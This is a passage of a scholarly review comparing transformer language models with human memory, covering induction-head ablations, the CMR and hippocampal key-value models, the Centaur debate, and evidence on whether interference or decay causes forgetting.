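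A second task explicitly required copying. The prompt contained examples of a list of 14 letters followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy a new list. Llama and Qwen learned the task, but Mistral and Gemma did not learn it reliably. After producing one letter, the tuned version of Llama continued with the correct next letter 98 per cent of the time. Removing 50 of its induction heads reduced this to 28 per cent, compared with 90 per cent after removing 50 random heads. With 100 heads removed, performance was poor in both conditions, at 12 and 21 per cent, so the contrast depends on the number of heads removed.

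These ablations show that the models need induction heads to continue a sequence. They are weaker evidence about human memory, because the experimenters selected heads that attend to the next word, and any account of those heads would predict that removing them disrupts this behaviour. The task also required exact order, whereas the two-sided human curve comes from people who could recall words in any order. According to Evans (2024), people show the contiguity effect across different list lengths, delays and ages, which suggests that it is automatic rather than a strategy chosen for a particular test.

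### How the preference develops in training

In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of GPT-2 from scratch to see when the preference for the next word appears. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of that word rose roughly tenfold. Switching off the roughly 5 per cent of heads with high induction scores removed the preference. Switching off an equal number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect.

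In the induction heads, attention fell off gradually after the next word but not in the backward direction. The decline was usually fast. When Mistry and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to it, the time constant, the distance over which attention falls to 37 per cent of its starting value, was mostly between two and four tokens. With a time constant of three, only 5 per cent remains after nine tokens. Human contiguity extends much further, and experimenters have found it between items studied hundreds of seconds apart.

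The researchers also varied the strength of the signal that encodes each token's position in GPT-2. Without this signal, the smaller model had 6 heads that met their criterion for induction, compared with 20 at normal strength, and the average induction score was less than half as high. Yet the two versions predicted ordinary text equally well. This counts against the idea that learning to predict language forces a model to organise memory by time in one particular way. However, the models were small, and a more demanding test might have shown a difference in how well the two versions predict text.

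### What a match to CMR implies about the brain

CMR is a model of behaviour, designed to reproduce the order in which people recall words. Several processes in the brain might produce that order, so a match between an attention head and CMR supports a claim about the brain only to the extent that CMR describes the brain correctly.

There is some evidence that the brain works as the context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model describes. Folkerts, Rutishauser and Howard (2018) recorded from individual neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, while people with epilepsy took a recognition test. The overall pattern of activity changed gradually over several minutes as the patients saw the list. When they later recognised an item with high confidence, the pattern partly returned to what it had been when they first saw that item. CMR predicts both the gradual change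 and the return.

*Neural Temporal Context Reinstatement of Event Structure During Memory Recall* reports similar evidence from electrical scalp recordings of 170 people in a free recall experiment. Their brain activity during recall again resembled the context from study. Items separated by a boundary between events had less similar contexts, and this disruption reappeared at recall. CMR predicted these results.

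Evidence from brain damage is more direct, because it shows what happens when part of the system fails. People with amnesia usually recall too few words for anyone to study their recall order. Palombo, Di Lascio and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting the items several times in the same order (*Medial temporal lobe amnesia is associated with a deficit in recovering temporal context*, 2018). Patients with damage to the medial temporal lobe began recall at much the same places in the list as healthy people, but moved from one item to the next differently. A model closely related to CMR fitted the patients' results best when it could no longer bring back an earlier context.

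This resembles the ablation results because in both cases damage to one part of a system mainly affects the move from one item to its neighbour. The resemblance is limited, since a lesion affects a large region with many functions, whereas the experimenters removed heads chosen for a particular attention pattern. Some models also began to favour the repeated word itself after losing their induction heads. To make the comparison closer, researchers would need to show that ablation changes the whole curve as amnesia does, including which items remain easy to recall first.

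The neural evidence also best supports the part of CMR that transformers are least known to share, a state that changes gradually and later returns. Folkerts and colleagues observed such a state in neural recordings, but standard transformers receive a position for each token and do not need one. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deeper models may build one as information passes from layer to layer, but they did not test this. Until someone finds such a state in transformers, the recordings support CMR as an account of human memory but do not show that transformers work the same way.

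### Keys and values in the hippocampus

Other researchers compare transformers directly with models of the hippocampus, rather than comparing recall order. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, start from the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of how animals learn the layout of a space. It tracks location by adding up movements, and stores each location together with what the animal perceives there. To predict what lies ahead, it calculates the next location and retrieves the perceptions stored with similar locations. With some simplifications, a single retrieval step is attention without softmax, where the locations are the queries and keys and the perceptions are the values.

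They then built a transformer that works in this way. Its queries and keys contain only position, its values contain only perceptions, and it updates position with each movement instead of using fixed position codes. It learned to predict observations in many simulated environments. After moving north, east and south, for example, it could predict that moving west would bring back the first observation, even though it had never made that move from there. Some of its position codes came to resemble grid cells, and the units that hold the attention weights resembled place cells, which respond at particular locations.

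Whittington and colleagues base their claim on the mathematical relationship between the transformer and an existing model of the hippocampus, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, rather than on these resemblances. This protects the claim from the dispute over how easily grid cells appear in trained networks, but makes it depend on whether that model is right. They also had to change the transformer to obtain the match, and ordinary language models lack those changes.

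Gershman and colleagues propose a broader division of labour, in which the hippocampus stores keys and the neocortex stores values. They compare the keys to a book's index and the values to its text. A system that stores the two separately can make keys different enough for a query to find the right one and still preserve the content accurately in the values.

Gershman and colleagues cite evidence from people and rats. As people learn overlapping routes, their hippocampal activity for the shared stretches becomes less similar, eventually less similar than for places that have less in common. People who show more of this separation also tell the routes apart more accurately. Rats shocked in one place froze only there a day later, but after a week they also froze in a second place. A brief return to the first place restored the distinction, except in rats with hippocampal damage. Gershman and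 colleagues interpret the return visit as a precise cue that activates the right key.

Gershman and colleagues' third kind of evidence concerns information that guides retrieval but people cannot report. People can often judge whether they know the answer to a question faster than they can give it, and their feeling of knowing predicts, imperfectly, whether they will recognise the answer later. This could happen because a query can match a key without retrieving its value. Partial retrieval of the answer, which many older models assume, could also explain it, although Gershman and colleagues argue that the speed of the judgements counts against this explanation.

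If they are right, the embedding stores in Barman and colleagues' experiments lack an important feature of human memory. Those stores use the same embedding to find an item and to represent its meaning, so items with similar meanings always compete. Separate keys for finding items would reduce this competition, as pattern separation does, but a poor cue could still match the wrong key.

Researchers who describe the hippocampus as a key-value memory share the general idea that it matches a cue to stored patterns, but they disagree about where the brain keeps the content and how it forms the keys. In the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, the same hippocampal pattern serves as both key and value. In another model that Gershman and colleagues discuss, the keys are fixed and partly random, whereas a transformer learns how to produce its keys. Gershman and colleagues consider it an open question how neurons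 could carry out the whole process.

It is also unclear which brain region transformers should be compared with. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) compares them with the hippocampus but describes the analogy as functional, not anatomical. Whittington and colleagues point out that people with severe hippocampal damage can still speak and understand language, which is what language models do best. They suggest that the cortex may have its own similar but shorter-lived memory for such tasks. If so, the closest counterpart to a language model's context window would be in the cortex, whereas most of the evidence for CMR comes from the hippocampus.

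## The sceptical view of matching behaviour

The geometric, environmental and algorithmic views all rest on an inference from a similarity in behaviour to its cause. Sceptics object to that inference.

### Why a match does not prove a shared mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, put this objection into formal logic. They found that researchers comparing artificial networks with brains repeatedly assume that if a model's output correlates with human data, the model does what people do. When the researchers find such a correlation, they conclude that their model does what people do. The conclusion follows, but the assumption is false because very different systems can produce the same data. Guest and Martin accept only the converse, that if a model does what people do, its output will correlate with human data.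 Using that converse to infer a model's mechanism from a match is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

Their example is two clocks that look identical and show the same time, one run by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Opening the clockwork one reveals nothing about how the digital one works. Someone who assumed that matching displays meant matching mechanisms might conclude that the digital clock needs winding. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for the possibility that many different mechanisms can perform the same function.

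But the clocks agree because their makers built both to follow the same day, so the agreement is good evidence of a shared task. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) think language models reveal about as much about the mechanisms of human language as aeroplanes reveal about how birds fly. Aeroplanes and birds also share a constraint, since both have to generate enough lift to carry their weight. Both analogies count against inferring a shared mechanism, but they are compatible with a shared constraint.

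Kodner and colleagues also point out that matching behaviour can hide a large difference in how much language models and people learn from. Children encounter at most about ten million words a year, whereas GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly 30,000 years' worth at that rate.

Guest and Martin complain that researchers apply the faulty argument only when it favours their models. Changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers who see this usually say that the classifier needs different training or an extra component, and rarely conclude that it is unlike human vision. They also don't count it against a model if its memory is far better than a person's. A mismatch need not mean that the mechanisms differ, since two pendulum clocks with the same works will disagree if their pendulums differ in length. But researchers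 who treat matches as evidence for a shared mechanism must treat mismatches as at least some evidence against it.

Guest and Martin want researchers to name the properties that a neural network and a brain are supposed to share, and to check that those properties explain something. They do not reject neural networks as models of the mind. For example, deep networks and brains both transform their inputs nonlinearly, but this is true of everything the brain does, so it explains nothing in particular. The claim that both retrieve by similarity is more informative, but it has a milder form of the same weakness because it also fits many rival theories of memory.

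### Models that mimic each other

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone compared people with language models. In an experiment Saul Sternberg published in 1966, people memorised up to six digits and then judged whether a test digit was one of them. Each additional memorised digit added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one at a time. In the early 1970s, James Townsend showed that comparing all the digits at once could produce the same times if the comparisons shared a fixed capacity.

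A search that checks items one at a time and a search that checks them all at once can have the same distribution of total search times, so no number of measurements of those times could distinguish them. Suppose the first search compares four digits one at a time, and each comparison takes a random, exponentially distributed time averaging 40 milliseconds. The whole search then takes 160 milliseconds on average. The second search works on all four digits at once and gives each a quarter of its capacity, so any one comparison would take 160 milliseconds on average at that rate. The first of the four to finish takes only 40 milliseconds on average. The search then divides its whole capacity among the other three, and the next comparison finishes after another 40 milliseconds on average. This continues until the fourth comparison finishes, at 160 milliseconds on average.

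John Anderson, the psychologist who later developed rational analysis, made a more general argument in 1978. Psychologists were then debating whether people store mental images as something like pictures or something like sentences. Anderson pointed out that a stored representation produces no behaviour until some process uses it, and that a change in the process can compensate for a change in the representation. If every picture can be converted into a description and back without loss, a mind that stores descriptions can do whatever a mind that stores pictures does, by converting the description into a picture, performing the same operation, and converting the result back. Critics replied that the extra steps would take time and complicate the theory, so response times and simplicity could still count against it.

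Neural networks are particularly good at mimicking other systems. Guest and Martin quote the psychologist Dominic Massaro, who complained in 1988 that a single network could simulate results that seemed to imply mutually exclusive psychological processes. But two models that match on one measurement may differ on another. Townsend later argued that better experiments could distinguish serial from parallel search.

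### Other causes of a human-like forgetting curve

Forgetting curves are easy to mimic. Imagine a memory in which nothing competes with anything else and each item simply decays. An item with a decay rate of λ has a probability of exp(−λt) of surviving until time t, which is an ordinary exponential curve. Now let the decay rate differ from item to item according to a gamma distribution, a standard way to describe quantities that are always positive. The distribution has two settings, a shape k and a scale θ. The average retention across all the items is then

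R(t) = (1 + θt)^(−k)

At long delays, this is a power function with k as its exponent. If k is 0.5 and θ is 1 per day, the memory retains 71 per cent of its items after one day, 33 per cent after eight days and 18 per cent after 30 days. The memory has no competitors, yet its exponent is the 0.5 that Barman and colleagues take to be the human value.

If every item instead decayed at the average rate of 0.5 per day, retention would be 61 per cent after one day, 2 per cent after eight and almost zero after 30. The curves differ because the fastest-decaying items disappear first. The average decay rate of the surviving items therefore falls from 0.5 per day at the start to 0.06 on day 8 and 0.02 on day 30, although no item's rate has changed.

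*The Price of Meaning* also derives a power function by averaging over unequal items. Its items differ in how crowded their neighbourhoods are, whereas here they could differ for any reason, such as how much attention a person gave each one. If new competitors arrive at a steady rate, the two accounts can produce identical curves. We therefore cannot tell from the shape of the average curve whether crowding or decay caused the forgetting.

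Wayne Wickelgren proposed a third account in 1974, in which memories become less fragile as they age. Even if all items are alike and do not compete, retention still follows (1 + θt)^(−k) exactly when each item's decay rate starts at kθ and falls in proportion to 1/(1 + θt).

In two 1997 papers, researchers disagreed about whether averaging explains the human curve. Richard Anderson and Ryan Tweney showed that if individual people forget exponentially but at different rates, the average of their scores can look like a power function. They recommended the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their scores. The geometric mean of several exponential curves is another exponential, so this kind of averaging cannot turn them into a power function. John Wixted and Ebbe Ebbesen then reanalysed their own earlier data with geometric means and found that the power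 function fitted about as well as before. When they fitted each person's results separately, the power function still described them much better than an exponential did.

These results make it unlikely that averaging over people produced the power function in Wixted and Ebbesen's data, but they don't rule out averaging over items. A single item on a single test is either remembered or forgotten, so even one person's forgetting curve must combine many items. The gamma example could therefore apply to the items within each person's curve.

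The human curve may not be a power function. In 1996, David Rubin and Amy Wenzel fitted 105 functions, each with two adjustable numbers, to 210 published sets of data on retention. Four functions fitted best, and the data did not clearly separate them: a logarithm, a power function, an exponential in the square root of time, and a hyperbola in the square root of time. *The Price of Meaning* predicts the third of these for a single item when α, which describes how quickly new competitors stop arriving, is 0.5. The data are consistent with this prediction of the geometric view, but they do not clearly favour it over the other three functions.

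### How much evidence a match provides

Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000) that readers cannot tell from a good fit how many other results the theory could have fitted, how firmly the data exclude the results it could not fit, or how likely those other results were in the first place. They found no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. They recommend working out which plausible results would contradict a theory and checking whether the data are precise enough to exclude them. The embedding store's forgetting exponent does badly by this standard, because Barman and colleagues tuned the store's settings, and estimates of the human exponent vary several-fold.

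However, a demand for logical proof would rule out most of science. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash also infers a cause from its effect, and might be wrong. Scientists often accept whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence, which is called abduction or inference to the best explanation. Guest and Martin acknowledge that abduction has the same logical form as the fallacy they criticise, and they recommend that researchers present their arguments as abduction instead of proof. But they warn that abduction works only when there are good explanations to choose from, which may not yet be the case for the brain.

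On this approach, the value of a match depends on how likely it would have been without a shared mechanism. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if the mechanism is shared ÷ chance of a match if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the diagnostic value of the match. The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. They are based on the assumption that a shared mechanism and its absence were equally likely beforehand.

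| Chance of a match if the mechanism is shared | Chance of a match if it is not | Diagnostic value of a match | Probability of a shared mechanism after a match | Probability after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% | 10% |

In the first row, a match raises the probability by only 10 percentage points, whereas a mismatch would lower it by 30, so a researcher who counts the matches and explains away the mismatches is discarding the more informative result. The probability after a match also depends on the initial probability. If a shared mechanism initially had only a 10 per cent probability, a match would raise it to 14 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

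Several weak matches can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Three independent matches with a diagnostic value of 1.5 each would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 77 per cent. But forgetting, false alarms to lures and near misses in an embedding store are not independent. Any memory that retrieves by similarity is prone to all three, so after the first match the others are less surprising, whatever the mechanism.

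The chance that a system would match human memory without sharing its mechanism is hard to estimate, because it depends on all the other ways a memory could be built. The chance must be high for a forgetting curve that is steep at first and then flattens, since memories decaying at different rates, memories becoming more durable over time, and competition between memories can all produce one. It would be much lower for a detailed pattern, such as which of many word lists mislead people most. Rosa Cao and Yamins defend the contravariance principle, which is in effect the claim that this chance falls as the task becomes harder.

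### Centaur and its critics

The same disagreement arose in 2025 over Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled Psych-101, a dataset of more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They rewrote each experiment as text and used it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They left Llama's original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. During training, they scored the model's predictions only on the words that recorded people's responses, so it learned to predict what a participant would do next.

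Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average penalty, calculated from the probability it gave to each person's actual response, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for a collection of specialised psychological models. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent respectively. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had such a model to compare.

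Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from those in its training data. One changed the story of a decision game so that players travelled by magic carpet instead of spaceship. Another offered three options where similar games in the training data had offered two. Centaur predicted people's answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although its training data contained no logic experiments. When Binz and colleagues let it play some games by itself, feeding its own choices back to it, its scores and strategies resembled people's.

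In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues welcome the dataset but reject the conclusions. They argue that Binz and colleagues did not test the model severely, so nobody knows whether it reproduces many of the effects that matter to psychological theory. They also argue that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Finally, they argue that successful prediction is not explanation, so even if Centaur passed every test, it would be unclear what psychologists had learned.

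One of Centaur's clearest failures was in short-term memory. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news article from *Science*, Bowers and colleagues found that the model could recall up to 256 digits, while people can usually repeat about seven. They could also prompt it to respond with a supposed reaction time of one millisecond. Bowers, like Guest and Martin, compared the model and the mind to two clocks that show the same time but work differently.

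The digit result is strong evidence that Centaur does not share the mechanism of human short-term memory, however well it predicts ordinary participants. A system with the human limit would almost never recall 256 digits, but a transformer can retrieve them from its context window. Centaur's defenders could reply that its training data did not include human performance on such long lists. That may explain Centaur's failure to reproduce the human limit, but people reach their limit without having to learn where it is.

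Other language models also differ from people on this kind of task. *CogBattery* (2026) reports that models repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75 per cent of the time, and people 33 per cent. But when reversing lists of only three digits, models were right 61 per cent of the time and people 96 per cent. The digits remained visible to the models, so these figures do not measure their memory capacity, but they do suggest that the models' difficulties have a different source from people's. Copying a list forwards is easy for a system with induction heads, while people's main difficulty is retaining the digits.

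In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2026), Wei Liu and Nai Ding questioned whether the model was following the experiments' instructions. When they replaced the instructions with an order to choose option A, Centaur still tended to give the answers that suited the original task, whereas a person would have chosen A. The result suggests that some of Centaur's accuracy comes from statistical patterns in the answers rather than an understanding of the task.

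Other systems can match Centaur's performance too. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) used the two-step task, a game psychologists use to study whether people plan ahead. They described the task's structure to other language models but did not train them on it. Some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Another argument for Centaur is that its internal representations became more like human brain activity after fine-tuning, as Binz and colleagues had reported. But models without special training also matched human brain activity closely, which weakens this argument. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that a model and a person may have similar representations because they are responding to similar tasks, whatever processes they use.

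A model could still be useful without sharing any human mechanism. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) compares Centaur with AlphaFold, an AI system that accurately predicts protein shapes without simulating how proteins fold. By this standard, a simulated participant would only have to reproduce what people do, including in new experiments. The paper concludes that Centaur is an important step but not yet reliable enough.

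Binz partly accepts the point about explanation. When Carl Zimmer of the *New York Times* (2025) asked him whether Centaur pointed to a new theory of the mind, he replied that it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". He hopes it will serve as a benchmark for new theories. But he also argues that it has picked up something important about human cognition, because it predicts human players better than artificial ones. In the test he was referring to, Centaur correctly predicted 64 per cent of human responses and 35 per cent of artificial ones. This result is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since almost any system that learned from millions of human choices should predict people better than machines.

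The Nature paper contains a better answer to the charge that prediction cannot lead to explanation. Binz and colleagues used data from an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They used DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to generate a strategy that people might be using. Under this strategy, people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The strategy scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

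The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the strategy did not. In all of them, people had preferred a product that had fewer positive ratings but was supported by a more reliable expert. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score improved to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's. The revised strategy provides the explanation, and other psychologists can read and test it. Centaur helped the researchers find choices that a better theory should predict, and it could have done so even if its mechanism was nothing like a person's.

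## Whether noise, competition or time causes forgetting

Competition, decay and growing durability can all produce the same forgetting curve, so the curve's shape doesn't identify the cause. Experimenters can identify it only by changing one factor while holding the others constant. Barman and colleagues did this with embedding stores. They write that the debate between interference and decay now has a "concrete" resolution, in which decay alone produces almost no forgetting and competition produces a human-like amount. Their experiments support a weaker conclusion, because they omit a comparison that the stronger one needs.

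### The missing condition in the simulations

Old and new facts in the simulations have the same competitors. If nothing else depended on age, the store would retrieve both equally often, and the forgetting curve would be flat, however low the retrieval rate. The slope therefore depends on the time weight and the growing noise. In the main forgetting experiment, it may also depend on 64 numbers that Barman and colleagues added to each embedding to encode when the fact was stored.

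A complete test therefore has four conditions:

| | Nothing depends on age | Time weight or growing noise |
|---|---|---|
| No added competitors | no exponent reported | b = 0.009 (BGE-large, 64 dimensions); 0.678 (MiniLM) |
| 10,000 added competitors | no exponent reported | b = 0.105 (BGE-large, 64 dimensions, near competitors); 0.460 (main experiment) |

The important gap is at the bottom left. The first paper included zero among its noise levels, but its decay rates ran from 0.5 to 20. The second paper's ran from 0.01 to 0.5, so neither paper tested a model without the time weight. The spacing experiment comes closest to the missing condition, because growing noise is the only age-dependent term that Barman and colleagues describe there. Its retention was nearly perfect without noise, which is consistent with a flat curve.

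In Barman and colleagues' simulations, the slope of the forgetting curve depends on ageing and competition together. They do not make this point, but it follows from their retrieval rule. They rule out time because the curve is almost flat without competitors (right-hand column). The same mistaken reasoning would rule out competition, because the curve should also be flat when there are competitors but memories do not age (bottom row). In these simulations, "interference, not decay" can only mean that, once memories age, the number of competitors determines how steep the curve is. The results support that claim well.

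Even that flat curve depends on the store always returning its highest-ranked item. If the store instead returned an item only when its weighted score was at least 0.5, it could fail to return even a perfect match with no competitors. With a decay rate of 0.5 per day, this would happen after six days, when the weight falls to 0.5. People often fail to recall anything, which is closer to the second rule than to the first.

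MiniLM forgot steeply even with no added competitors, because the 200 target sentences still competed with one another. The claim that decay alone gives an exponent below 0.01 therefore holds for BGE-large but not for MiniLM.

Some designers of memory software for AI agents program the effects of time and competition separately. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026), the importance of an unconsolidated memory halves about every 29 days. A separate score marks memories for deletion if they resemble others, with interference from newer memories weighted at 0.6 and from older ones at 0.4. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) describes a similar system as forgetting "because a policy decided to". A human-like forgetting curve from such software would reflect its designers' settings.

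### Sleep and later experience

Experimenters cannot stop time from passing for people, but they can vary what people do between learning and recall. In 1924, John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach compared sleep with waking. Two students learned lists of ten nonsense syllables and tried to recall them one, two, four or eight hours later. After eight hours awake, they recalled about one syllable. After eight hours mostly asleep, they recalled between five and six, about as many as after two hours of sleep. If time alone weakened the memories, recall should have kept falling between the second and eighth hours.

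The idea came from an oddity in Ebbinghaus's data. According to *Memory for Semantically Related and Unrelated Declarative Information*, he lost only 2.1 per cent of the material between 8.8 hours and one day after learning it, but about three times as much over the following 24 hours. He slept for much of the first interval. Ebbinghaus rejected sleep as the explanation for the slower forgetting, but Jenkins and Dallenbach accepted it and described forgetting as "interference, inhibition, or obliteration of the old by the new".

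Time of day complicates such comparisons. Murre and Dros describe another early forgetting curve, by Radossawljewitsch, in which savings were 47 per cent after eight hours but 69 per cent after a day. Participants relearned all the eight-hour lists in the afternoon, when they learned more slowly, so the difference may overstate the benefit of sleep. A later researcher suggested correcting the eight-hour figure to 66 per cent, which would remove most of the difference.

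Sleep may also make memories more resistant to interference, rather than only postponing it. If it only postponed interference, new learning the next morning should do as much damage as new learning the day before. Ellenbogen, Hulbert and colleagues (2009), in *The Sleeping Brain's Influence on Verbal Memory*, gave people interfering material before the final test. People who had slept remembered more than those who had stayed awake, and the interfering material widened the gap, which suggests that sleep had protected the memories. But Bailes, Caldwell and colleagues (2020), in *Does sleep protect memories against interference?*, repeated the procedure and could not reproduce the protection. Abel, Nickl and colleagues (2023), in *The role of sleep for memory consolidation*, note that the original 2006 study was small and that later results were mixed.

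Over 12 hours, people lose some word pairs they could recall at first and gain some they could not. An average score combines these two changes, but Fenn and Hambrick (2012) measured them separately. People who slept lost fewer pairs and gained more than those who stayed awake, and the difference was larger for losses. The gains show that some early failures were in retrieval, because a memory that had disappeared could not have come back by itself.

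Any demanding mental task after learning may also cause forgetting, even if it doesn't resemble what the person learned. *Does Recall after Sleep-Dependent Memory Consolidation Reinstate Sensitivity to Retroactive Interference?* calls this diversion interference. Among sleep-deprived participants, those who learned word pairs in the evening later recalled more than those who learned them in the morning, although the delay before recall was about the same for both groups. The morning group had done more between learning and their first sleep.

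If mental effort soon after learning causes forgetting, quiet rest should help. *Should we all just take 10?* (Parra, Zhang and Radvansky, 2026) combined 142 measurements from 51 studies that compared a short rest after learning with a demanding task. Rest helped patients more than healthy people and older adults more than younger ones, and many studies of healthy young adults had found no significant benefit. Where rest does help, competition between similar memories is a hard way to explain it. A more natural explanation is that effort disrupts a process that stabilises new memories, and an embedding store has no such process.

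### Earlier learning

Jenkins and Dallenbach thought mainly of retroactive interference, in which new learning impairs older memories. In 1957 Benton Underwood argued that psychologists had underestimated proactive interference, in which older learning impairs newer memories. He compared published experiments in which people learned a list and recalled it a day later. People who had learned no earlier lists in the laboratory forgot about a quarter of the material, while those who had learned many forgot about three-quarters. Ebbinghaus had learned hundreds of lists, so his steep forgetting curve may reflect his earlier learning as much as the passing of time.

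Underwood's explanation has the same gap as the simulations. People already had the earlier lists in memory when they learned the last one, yet they could recite the last list at that point. Something must have changed over the next day to make the earlier lists interfere more. Old associations might have regained strength, or people might have lost track of which words belonged to which list. Both changes happen over time, but neither requires the memory of the last list to decay.

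Geoffrey Keppel and Underwood came close to running all four conditions in 1962. Lloyd and Margaret Peterson had found that people who counted backwards forgot most sets of three consonants within 18 seconds, a result that many psychologists took as evidence of decay. Keppel and Underwood looked at each trial separately and found that people forgot almost nothing in 18 seconds on the first trial, when there were no earlier consonants to compete. On later trials they forgot more, particularly after the longer delays. Forgetting therefore depended on both earlier trials and a delay, the combination that produces a slope in the embedding store. The earlier trials may not be strictly necessary, because Alan Baddeley and a colleague reported in 1971 that people forgot a little over a few seconds even on a first trial.

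### The dispute over short-term memory

Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos hold that time does cause forgetting over a few seconds. In their theory, a short-term memory decays whenever a person attends to something else, and recovers when attention returns to it. What matters is the cognitive load of the other task, the proportion of time for which it occupies attention:

load = number of steps × attention time per step ÷ total time

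Four steps that each take half a second give a load of 0.5 if the person has four seconds for them, and 0.25 if the person has eight. The theory predicts better memory in the second case, even though twice as much time passes, because the person has six free seconds instead of two. Barrouillet and Camos found that the number of items people could remember fell almost in a straight line as the load rose.

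Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky explain the same result without decay. They propose that each step of the other task leaves material in memory that interferes with the items, and that people use free time to remove it. In one experiment, Lewandowsky and others trained people to recall lists at different speeds while repeating an irrelevant word, which prevented them from rehearsing. People recalled the lists almost as well at the slowest speed as at the fastest, even though each item took four times as long. In another, Lewandowsky, Oberauer and a colleague found that saying the same irrelevant word several times harmed recall no more than saying it once, but saying several different words harmed it more. Decay should depend on how long the distraction lasts, not on whether the words differ.

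Barrouillet and two colleagues replied in 2012 with an experiment meant to change how long a distracting task took without changing its content. Between memorizing items, people checked multiplications. Some saw them in digits and others in words, which take longer to read. With equal free time afterwards, people remembered less when the multiplications were in words. Oberauer and Lewandowsky can answer that reading words also creates more verbal interference, so the change in duration again brought a change in content. Each side can still reinterpret every manipulation the other has tried.

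Over several minutes, there is better evidence that the number of intervening items affects forgetting more than elapsed time does. In *Forgetting dynamics for items of different categories*, Tsodyks's group showed people a stream of 200 items and paused at random to ask which of two items had appeared before. They tested memory for the first ten items in the stream. One version presented an item every 1.5 seconds and the other every 2.5 seconds, so 199 later items took about five minutes in one and eight in the other. For both verbs and sketches, the forgetting curves at the two speeds were nearly the same when plotted against the number of items shown.

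The slower version also showed each item for two seconds instead of one. The longer viewing could have improved learning and so offset some extra decay, although Tsodyks's group had expected that it might improve memory for verbs and found little sign that it did. Varying the length of a blank delay would better separate the effects of learning and decay. The researchers also analysed only participants who made no mistakes when asked about the item before last, and fewer people met this standard in the slower version.

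Their mathematical model shows that interference can produce a gradual decline in memory without any effect of time itself. Each item has a random strength, and a new item erases every older item that is weaker. An item survives t later ones only if it is the strongest of the t + 1, which has a probability of 1/(t + 1), or 10 per cent after nine later items. If each item instead has two independent strengths, and a new item must exceed both to erase an older one, 29 per cent survive. The model fitted the results for verbs with four strengths per item, nouns with five, and sentences and sketches with seven.

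The model works because new items damage old ones but never the reverse. In an embedding store, a competitor is equally harmful whether it arrived before or after the target. Similarity also plays no part in the model, so even if the model is right, it supports a form of interference that differs from the crowding in an embedding store.

### What happens to a forgotten memory in the brain

When a person fails to recall something, the memory may be lost, or it may still be stored but inaccessible. Behaviour alone rarely distinguishes the two, but in mice researchers can try to activate a memory directly. In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues gave mice a shock in a particular box and used a genetic technique to make the hippocampal cells active at the time sensitive to light. Some mice then received a drug that prevents new memories from stabilising by blocking the production of new proteins.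 A day later, these mice showed little fear in the box. When the researchers shone light on the light-sensitive cells, however, they froze as much as untreated mice did.

The cells, known as an engram, must therefore have kept enough information to produce the fear, even though the sight and smell of the box no longer triggered it. However, the drug caused this amnesia, and everyday forgetting may be different. In a 2023 study from Ryan's laboratory that came closer to everyday forgetting, mice explored an object, then forgot it after an interfering experience. Their engram cells became less active at the test, and light again brought the memory back. This favours the view, shared by Barman and colleagues, that interference blocks access to a memory without erasing it.

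Other forgetting depends on processes that weaken memories. In 2010 Yichun Shuai and colleagues studied fruit flies that had learned to avoid a smell, a memory that normally lasts a few hours. Inhibiting a protein called Rac made the memory last more than a day, while increasing Rac's activity made it fade faster. Inhibiting Rac also prevented new learning from disrupting the old memory, so the same protein contributed to what psychologists would call decay and interference.

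Jacob Berry, Ronald Davis and colleagues found in 2012 that certain dopamine neurons in flies stay active after learning and weaken the new memory. Blocking their signals after training slowed the forgetting. The laboratory later reported that sleep quietens these neurons, so the Jenkins and Dallenbach result might arise partly because sleep reduces a forgetting signal, as well as because it keeps out new experiences. Fly memories are very different from lists of syllables, but Paola Migues and colleagues reported related evidence from rats in 2016. The rats remembered object locations for longer when a drug stopped their synapses from removing a type of receptor.

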